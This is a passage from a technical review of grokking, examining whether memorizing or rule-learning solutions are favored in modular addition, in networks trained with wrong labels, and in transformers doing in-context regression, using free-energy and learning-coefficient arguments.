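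| Height of the ridge above the memorizing valley | Odds in favor of the rule at equilibrium | Relative time to reach the rule | Relative time to return to memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 148 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 148 to 1 | 22,000 | 3.3 million |
| 20 | 148 to 1 | 485 million | 72 billion |

The crossover formula λ_gen/c gives only the posterior odds. Cullen and colleagues apply Bayesian theory to training because gradient descent with noise and a constant step size often approximates sampling from a posterior. This reasoning helps only if training runs long enough to cross the ridge. Levine proposes comparing the posterior's preference with the behavior of gradient descent first in deep linear networks, where the course of learning can be solved exactly.

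Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, measured waiting times in such a network, with three layers, 170 weights and two features to learn. Weight decay creates a trap in networks with at least three layers. Strengthening a very weak feature increases the weight penalty more than it reduces the error, so the network can remain without the feature even if learning it fully would lower the total loss.

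From random weights, the network learned both features in about 10 passes through the data. When the researchers started it in a state with only one feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 passes and then learned the other abruptly. When they started it with neither feature, it took more than 10,000 passes. At lower learning rates, the waiting time from the one-feature state closely followed the exponential law, with the learning rate divided by the batch size acting as the temperature.

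The height of the ridge was hard to predict even in this small network. Along the lowest path out of the trap, the loss rises by only about 0.003, but the measured waiting times imply an effective ridge height of 0.15, about 50 times as high. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the weights can move. A calculation for modular addition would have to include the same effect in a far larger space.

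They also produced a curve that looks like grokking by training on 25 examples. Test error stayed high for about 1,500 passes and then fell sharply. The network could not memorize its noisy training data, so the delay did not involve a memorizing solution. But the researchers had deliberately placed the network in the trap, so the experiment shows only that trapping can cause a delay, not that it causes the delay in modular addition.

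Trapping predicts *hysteresis*, meaning that the threshold depends on the direction of the change. A network that starts from random weights should need more data to learn the rule than a network that starts with the rule needs to keep it. Varma and colleagues' transformers showed this pattern. The gap depends on the ridge and the length of training, so this explanation predicts no fixed critical dataset size.

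The weak correlation that Lakkapragada found between the fall in free energy and the waiting time is not surprising, because in the table above the waiting time varies by a factor of millions while the difference in free energy stays the same. The fit also needs an effective temperature, which nobody has measured independently. It needs one because, at the temperature of the posterior, a difference of one unit in λ would change the waiting time by a factor of n, or about 1,124, but the runs had only 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, which can't distinguish waits that differ by more than a factor of 100.

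There may be no ridge between memorizing and generalizing states. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarizes work by Zhang and colleagues comparing grokking to the slow settling of glass. They found that generalizing states fill a much larger volume of weight space than memorizing ones, and that the volume doesn't shrink at any point between the two. Even so, training with AdamW stays in the small memorizing region for a long time.

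*How to explain grokking* (2024) describes a random walk among weights with zero training loss, from narrow ravines where the network memorizes to a wide valley where it generalizes. A random walk takes roughly the square of the number of steps needed by direct motion, so a network that memorizes in a thousand steps might generalize after a million. In this account, the logarithm of the memorizing solution's volume falls linearly with the number of examples, which is the same assumption as a memorizing coefficient of c·n. The account could therefore include a complexity crossover and still explain why training takes so long to reach the favored solution.

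One rough way to look for a ridge is to vary the learning rate. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), networks took about 30,000 steps to generalize at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and about 1,000 at 10⁻². The paper interprets this as escape from a trapped state, but a ridge isn't needed to explain these results. Raising the learning rate a hundredfold shortened the wait only about thirtyfold. Larger steps alone could shorten it a hundredfold, and if there were a ridge, the exponential law should shorten it further.

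### A sharp transition at equilibrium

Learning could be abrupt even when networks were trained to equilibrium, which removes the problem of reaching the favored solution. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, added noise to gradient descent and ran it long enough for the final weights to be samples from the posterior. With little data or high noise, every neuron's weights fluctuated around values unrelated to the target. With more data or less noise, some neurons aligned with the target while others did not, much as droplets form in a vapor. The theory predicts that all of them align as the data increases or the noise decreases further. Physicists call a switch between two separate states like this a *first-order transition*.

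In one task, the target was a linear function plus a smaller cubic part. The inputs had 150 numbers, and the networks had 700 hidden neurons and 3,000 training examples. The theory places the transition where

n²·s/(σ⁴·d·N) ≈ 30.2,

where s is the scale of the output weights, σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of inputs and N is the number of neurons. In the experiment, networks began to learn the cubic part when σ² fell to about 0.18, which gives 30.2 in the formula. A fixed-feature model would need about half a million examples to learn that part, so learning new features reduced the amount of data more than a hundredfold.

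With the other settings fixed, this critical n is proportional to the variance of the noise. The formula λ_gen/c has no noise term, so an experimenter could retrain with twice the noise variance and see whether the critical n doubles.

In their analysis of modular addition, Rubin and colleagues included all p² pairs in the training set and varied the noise, so there is no critical dataset size. For p = 401, they calculated that some neurons should align with the waves once σ² falls below 0.227, and all of them below 0.175, with the error dropping by about 30% in between. Because the training set contains every pair, there are no unseen inputs on which a memorizing solution could fail. The calculation therefore describes a change from not having learned the rule to having learned it, and shows that the posterior can change abruptly without memorization competing with the rule.

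### Which learning rates help

If noise decides which solution training reaches, the learning rate should matter. Tian and Vaintrob report opposite effects of changing it. In Vaintrob's experiments with Panickssery, low learning rates favored memorization even with longer training to compensate, and Adam worked better than ordinary gradient descent.

Vaintrob favors the explanation that a memorizing solution is noisier. Each stored example depends on its own weights, so a step that improves one answer can damage another. When the network has learned the rule, most examples push the weights in the same direction. Large steps would therefore move the network out of a memorizing solution more easily than out of a generalizing one. Kaarel and Dmitry leave open whether the networks with low learning rates were permanently stuck or would have generalized after an extremely long time.

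A difference in the amount of data may explain why these results conflict. Tian expects large learning rates to help when data are plentiful and to hurt only near the boundary, where large steps can push a neuron away from a wave. Both observations could be correct if Panickssery and Vaintrob trained well above the boundary. Differences in architecture, loss or the range of learning rates could also explain the conflict.

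An experiment could vary both the learning rate and the dataset size in one architecture, starting some networks from random weights and others from weights that already implement the rule. If higher learning rates help with large datasets and hurt with small ones, that would support Tian's account. If the learning rate affects the networks that start from random weights but doesn't change the dataset size at which the other networks lose the rule, then it affects how training reaches a solution, not which solution is favored.

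## Tests with wrong labels and with many regression tasks

The crossover argument compares a network that stores every example with one that only computes the rule, but a network could also do some of each. This is hard to detect in modular addition with correct labels, because the stored answers and the rule's answers agree on the training set. If some training labels are wrong, the two disagree on those examples. To test whether memorizing gets more complex as there is more to memorize, researchers have used a different task, in which a transformer solves regression problems from examples in its input.

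### Storing wrong labels and computing the rule

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained networks on addition modulo 97 after replacing some of the training labels with random ones. The networks had 500 hidden neurons that squared their inputs, and were trained with squared error for 2,000 steps. In the main setting, the training set held half of the 9,409 input pairs, and 35% of those had random labels. A random label is correct one time in 97, so about 1,630 labels were wrong and 3,070 were correct.

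Without regularization, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy both on its training labels, including the wrong ones, and on unseen pairs, so it had memorized the wrong labels and still applied the rule to other pairs.

To find the neurons responsible, Doshi and colleagues scored each neuron by how closely its weights matched the single-frequency waves needed to compute the rule. The scores fell into two groups. Removing the least wave-like neurons one at a time lowered accuracy on the wrong labels, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. Removing the most wave-like neurons first had the opposite effect.

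Weight decay changed how many of the wrong labels the network stored.

| Weight decay | Accuracy on training labels | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Behavior on wrongly labeled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 100% | near 100% | Gives the wrong label |
| 5 | 70–90% | near 100% | Gives the wrong label on some, the true sum on others |
| 15 | about 65% | near 100% | Gives the true sum |
| 20 | chance | chance | Loses the rule after learning it |

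With a weight decay of 15, low training accuracy is a good sign, because the network's predictions differ from the labels only where the labels are wrong. With regularization, the network could also first fit all the labels and generalize, then suddenly drop to about 65% training accuracy as it discarded the wrong labels it had memorized. This order agrees with Vaintrob's picture, in which a tighter limit on complexity should first remove the least efficient circuits, which here are the ones that store the wrong labels.

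Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also turned memorizing neurons into generalizing ones. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output, left the memorizing neurons in place but reduced their influence.

Limited capacity can also keep a network from memorizing wrong labels. With large training sets, some 500-neuron networks gave the true sum for part of the wrongly labeled pairs even without regularization. Networks with 5,000 neurons did not, and Doshi and colleagues attribute the difference to their greater capacity to memorize.

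### The cost of a rule with exceptions

Suppose the rule has learning coefficient λ_gen and each stored example adds c. A network that learns the rule and stores k exceptions then has a coefficient of λ_gen + c·k, while a network that stores all n examples has c·n. The mixed solution is simpler when

n − k > λ_gen/c.

The left side of the formula is the number of correctly labeled examples, so adding wrong labels should not move the crossover as long as the network can store them. If all the labels are correct, every stored example adds complexity without improving the fit, so the formula does not explain why semi-grokked networks seem to settle on a mixture of memorizing and generalizing.

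If c = 1 and λ_gen = 8p = 776, then in the main setting of Doshi and colleagues, storing everything has a coefficient of about 4,700 and the mixed solution has one of about 2,400. The unregularized network found the mixed solution, which is the simpler of the two. With the same number of examples, storing everything should be simpler only if fewer than 776 labels are correct, which means that more than 83% are wrong.

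Doshi and colleagues varied the share of pairs used for training from 10% to 90% and the share of random labels from 0% to 90%. Networks memorized all their training data and failed to generalize when they had few pairs or very many random labels, as the formula suggests. Nobody seems to have checked whether the boundary between memorization and generalization falls at a fixed number of correct labels. Weight decay moved the boundary toward smaller datasets, and λ_gen/c has no term for weight decay. However, runs of 2,000 steps may have ended before some networks learned the rule.

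A network can also compute the rule and have a higher training loss on the wrong labels. Suppose it is trained with cross-entropy, gives the rule's answer a probability of 65% and divides the rest equally among the other 96 answers. Its total training loss is then about 10,500, or 6.4 per wrong label. Storing a wrong label instead adds c·log n to the free energy, which is 8.5 if c = 1 and 4.2 if c = 1/2.

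| Solution | Free energy if c = 1 and λ_gen = 776 | Free energy if c = 1/2 and λ_gen = 388 |
|---|---|---|
| Stores all 4,704 labels | 39,800 | 19,900 |
| Computes the rule and stores 1,630 exceptions | 20,300 | 10,200 |
| Computes the rule and ignores the wrong labels | 17,000 | 13,800 |

Storing everything is the worst choice in both columns, but the best choice depends on whether we count dimensions or measure λ, which differ by a factor of two. The unregularized networks kept their exceptions, which fits c = 1/2 better. This is weak evidence, because those networks were trained with squared error and gradient descent and may not have reached the solution that the posterior favors.

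Nobody appears to have estimated λ for networks trained on wrong labels, although the experiment would be simple. With n fixed, a plot of λ against k should be a straight line with slope c and intercept λ_gen. The sampler settings could also stay fixed, which would avoid the problems of comparing estimates across dataset sizes. A flat line would mean that λ depends on how many outputs the network has to match, regardless of whether it stores or computes them, as in the model with one memory weight per example.

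### When stored labels hide the rule

The formula λ_gen + c·k assumes that the rule and the exceptions use separate weights, so that their contributions to the learning coefficient add. They are less separate in networks with a different activation function. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained ReLU networks on half of the pairs for p = 113, with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. At 80%, only about 1,280 of the 6,384 labels are correct. With c = 1 and λ_gen = 904, the mixed solution is only 6% less complex than storing every label.

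With that many wrong labels, the networks generalized poorly, but their weights still contained the rule. Liu and Lu found it by filtering each neuron's weights, keeping only the strongest frequency in the output weights and the same frequency in the input weights. The filtered network was almost perfect on unseen pairs. A network made from the discarded frequencies still fitted many of the wrong labels but hardly generalized. The filter can't have created the rule, because the rule also depends on the waves in the input and output weights lining up, and filtering doesn't shift them.

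*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* also reports that this alignment largely survives label noise heavy enough to prevent generalization. Low test accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network has failed to learn the rule. If memorized answers can also hide the rule when the labels are clean, some thresholds based on accuracy overestimate the dataset size at which the rule first forms.

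Liu and Lu also tried dividing the network by neurons instead of by frequencies. The generalizing part did better on unseen pairs than the whole network but worse than the frequency-filtered network, so individual neurons must contribute to both generalization and memorization. When the same weights contribute to both, the resources needed need not equal the sum of what the rule and the exceptions would each need alone, because the two could share resources or interfere with each other. Interference would help explain why Huang and colleagues' transformers had to be so much larger to learn addition while memorizing random answers.

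### Regression from examples in the prompt

In modular addition, n is both the number of examples to memorize and the amount of evidence in the free energy. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses a task that separates these two quantities. The task tests *in-context learning*, in which a trained network learns a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights.

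Each input sequence has 16 pairs (x, y). Each x is a list of eight random numbers, and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight weights define the *task*, and they stay the same within a sequence but can differ between sequences. The transformer has to predict each y from the pairs before it. The researchers draw M tasks at random before training. Every training sequence uses one of these tasks, with new x and new noise.

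A transformer can store the M training tasks and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs seen so far. This strategy is the best one on the training tasks. The transformer can also use ridge regression, which estimates the task from the pairs alone by least squares and shrinks the estimate slightly toward zero. Ridge regression is the best strategy if any task could come up.

In a version with a single number x, a task is just a slope. Suppose the stored slopes are 2 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and every pair has x = 1 and happens to have no noise.

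| Pairs seen | True slope 2: stored tasks | True slope 2: ridge | True slope 1: stored tasks | True slope 1: ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.99 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 0.98 |

A transformer that stores the tasks estimates the slope better when the true slope is one it has stored, especially when it has seen only a few pairs. If the slope is new, its estimate stays wrong no matter how many pairs it sees.

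### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on different numbers of tasks. Transformers trained on few tasks behaved as if they had memorized them and failed on new ones, while those trained on many behaved like ridge regression and solved new tasks almost as well as possible.

To locate the change, the researchers increased the number of training sequences while keeping the number of tasks fixed. Below a threshold number of tasks, more sequences moved the transformer away from ridge regression and toward the stored tasks, while above it they moved the transformer closer to ridge regression. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, whether the extra sequences came from larger batches or longer training. For a smaller transformer with four layers, it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training four times as long didn't change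 that range.

Above the threshold, the transformers kept using ridge regression even though storing the tasks would have given a lower training loss. Storing blurred versions of the tasks can't fully explain this. Raventós and colleagues compared the transformers with a stored-task strategy that blurred each task by the best possible amount, and the transformers still did better on new tasks.

Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, as expected if storing tasks takes larger weights. In the ungrokking experiments, the threshold hardly depended on weight decay. Making the small transformer deeper or wider raised the threshold, while widening the large one had no effect. The threshold also grew roughly in proportion to the number of values in x, from about 16,000 tasks with 8 values to about 65,000 with 32. Longer tasks take more numbers to store, which on its own should lower the threshold.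 But a given number of tasks also covers less of a larger space, so storing them continues to give a lower loss up to a larger number of tasks.

### Estimates of λ for different numbers of tasks

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll and colleagues repeated the experiment and estimated λ. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on 153.6 million sequences, without weight decay. Transformers trained on up to 128 tasks ended up close to the stored-task strategy, and those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression.

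The transformers trained on 16 to 128 tasks showed the reverse of grokking. They first moved toward ridge regression and later switched to using the tasks they had memorized, so their loss on new tasks fell and then rose.

Unlike in modular addition, Watanabe's theory covers the memorizing solution here, because storing the tasks gives the lowest expected loss on the training distribution, even on new sequences. The memorizing solution's learning coefficient λ can therefore depend on M without the difficulties that arise when λ depends on n.

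Carroll and colleagues found that, for small M, the estimates for fully trained transformers increased with the number of tasks, as expected. The estimates passed the level for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where transformers began to approach ridge regression before switching. Above 32 tasks, the estimates stopped rising. Carroll and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that, with more tasks, the transformers may merely approximate the stored-task strategy. They used the same sampler settings for every M, so the trend doesn't come from a changing temperature. However, some sampler runs for the smallest task sets hadn't fully converged, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

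These estimates are the closest available test of whether λ grows with the amount memorized. They support growth up to 32 tasks but don't show that each task adds a fixed amount. They also can't show how large λ would be for a transformer that stored the tasks above the threshold, because no transformer trained on that many tasks ended up storing them.

### Why unequal losses change the argument

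The number of tasks, M, takes the place of n in the memorizing coefficient c·n. Storing more tasks requires more complexity, whereas ridge regression is the same method for any M. The comparison with modular addition fails on the equal-loss premise, because storing the tasks fits the training sequences better than ridge regression does. With ΔL for the gap in loss and n for the number of sequences, the difference in free energy is

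F_store − F_ridge = (λ_store − λ_ridge)·log n − n·ΔL.

If storing the tasks is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, it has the lower free energy from the start. If it is more accurate but more complex, ridge regression is favored at first, but for any finite M storing eventually has the lower free energy, just as the better-fitting hexagon replaced the pentagon. More sequences therefore favor memorization here, whereas more examples favor the rule in modular addition.

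Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ_ridge is 100 and each stored task adds 1.

| Tasks | λ_store | Loss gap ΔL | Storing is favored from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.01 | the start |
| 300 | 300 | 0.001 | 3 million sequences |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 171 million sequences |

In this example, a model trained on 153.6 million sequences would end up with ridge regression if there were 1,000 tasks and with stored tasks if there were 300, so a threshold would appear to lie between 300 and 1,000 tasks. That threshold would depend on the loss gap and the length of training as well as on complexity. The thresholds of Raventós and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues are therefore not estimates of λ_gen/c.

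Too little training doesn't easily explain the real thresholds, though. With 256 tasks, the transformer of Carroll and colleagues came closest to solving new tasks after 29,700 of its 150,000 training steps. It had plenty of time left to switch completely but didn't. They consider other explanations, including limited capacity, a loss of flexibility late in training, and the possibility that gradient descent doesn't follow the posterior. Smaller transformers had slightly lower thresholds, so capacity may play some part.

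*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes two thresholds in the number of tasks, each with a different cause. At the lower threshold, memorizing has become so slow that the general method forms first. Above the higher one, the transformer probably can't represent all the tasks. Neither cause involves a preference for simpler solutions.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that their account doesn't cover grokking, in which a network moves to a simpler solution with the same loss. They suggest that the smaller terms in the free energy, which the crossover formula assumes to be equal, could produce such a transition.

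### Predicting the transition from code length

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, model the same competition without λ. They write each strategy as a computer program, compress the program and its data with several standard tools, and take the smallest result as its complexity K. The stored-task program has to include the tasks, so its K grows with M. After N training steps, the log odds in favor of storing are

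γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − log 2·(K_store^β − K_general^β).

The constant α sets how quickly extra training loses its effect, β sets how strongly the network penalizes complexity, and γ is a scale factor. Wurgaft and colleagues convert the odds into probabilities and predict that the transformer's output will be the average of the two strategies' outputs, weighted by those probabilities.

They fitted the three constants to transformers' outputs from 11 training runs and then predicted outputs for other numbers of tasks and training steps. For linear regression, the model explained 97% of the variance on average. It also worked well on two other tasks, estimating the mix of colored balls in an urn and classifying items from labeled examples.

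This is strong evidence that a trade-off between loss and complexity can describe the transition, but weaker evidence about λ. The complexity term isn't multiplied by log N, and the fitted power β means that the complexity of memorization need not grow in proportion to M. That growth is derived from the length of the program, not measured from the network's weights.

The model's fitted β was smaller for wider transformers, which also memorized more. If the same held for modular addition, the crossover size would rise with width, but Huang and colleagues found that their threshold fell as width increased.

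The model also predicts that the time before a transformer switches to stored tasks grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. In the urn task, the measured times matched this prediction except for the two longest, which were longer than predicted. If the two strategies become nearly identical as M grows, ΔL goes to zero and the time before the switch can become infinite.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute what happens above the threshold that Raventós and colleagues reported. They found that the transformer slowly drifts toward storing the tasks even when there are many. The two results may be compatible, because Wurgaft and colleagues measured which strategy the transformer resembled more, while Raventós and colleagues measured its distance from each strategy separately. A transformer that approaches both strategies, but approaches the storing strategy faster, would produce both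 results.

The weighted average allows mixtures of the two strategies but still treats them as competing. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a case where they also help each other. A transformer trained on a task that it could solve either from context or from memory eventually combined the two. Earlier in training, it could solve the task from context alone, but this ability faded. The final strategy may have helped that earlier ability form. A free-energy comparison can rank finished solutions, but it has no term for one solution making another easier to learn.
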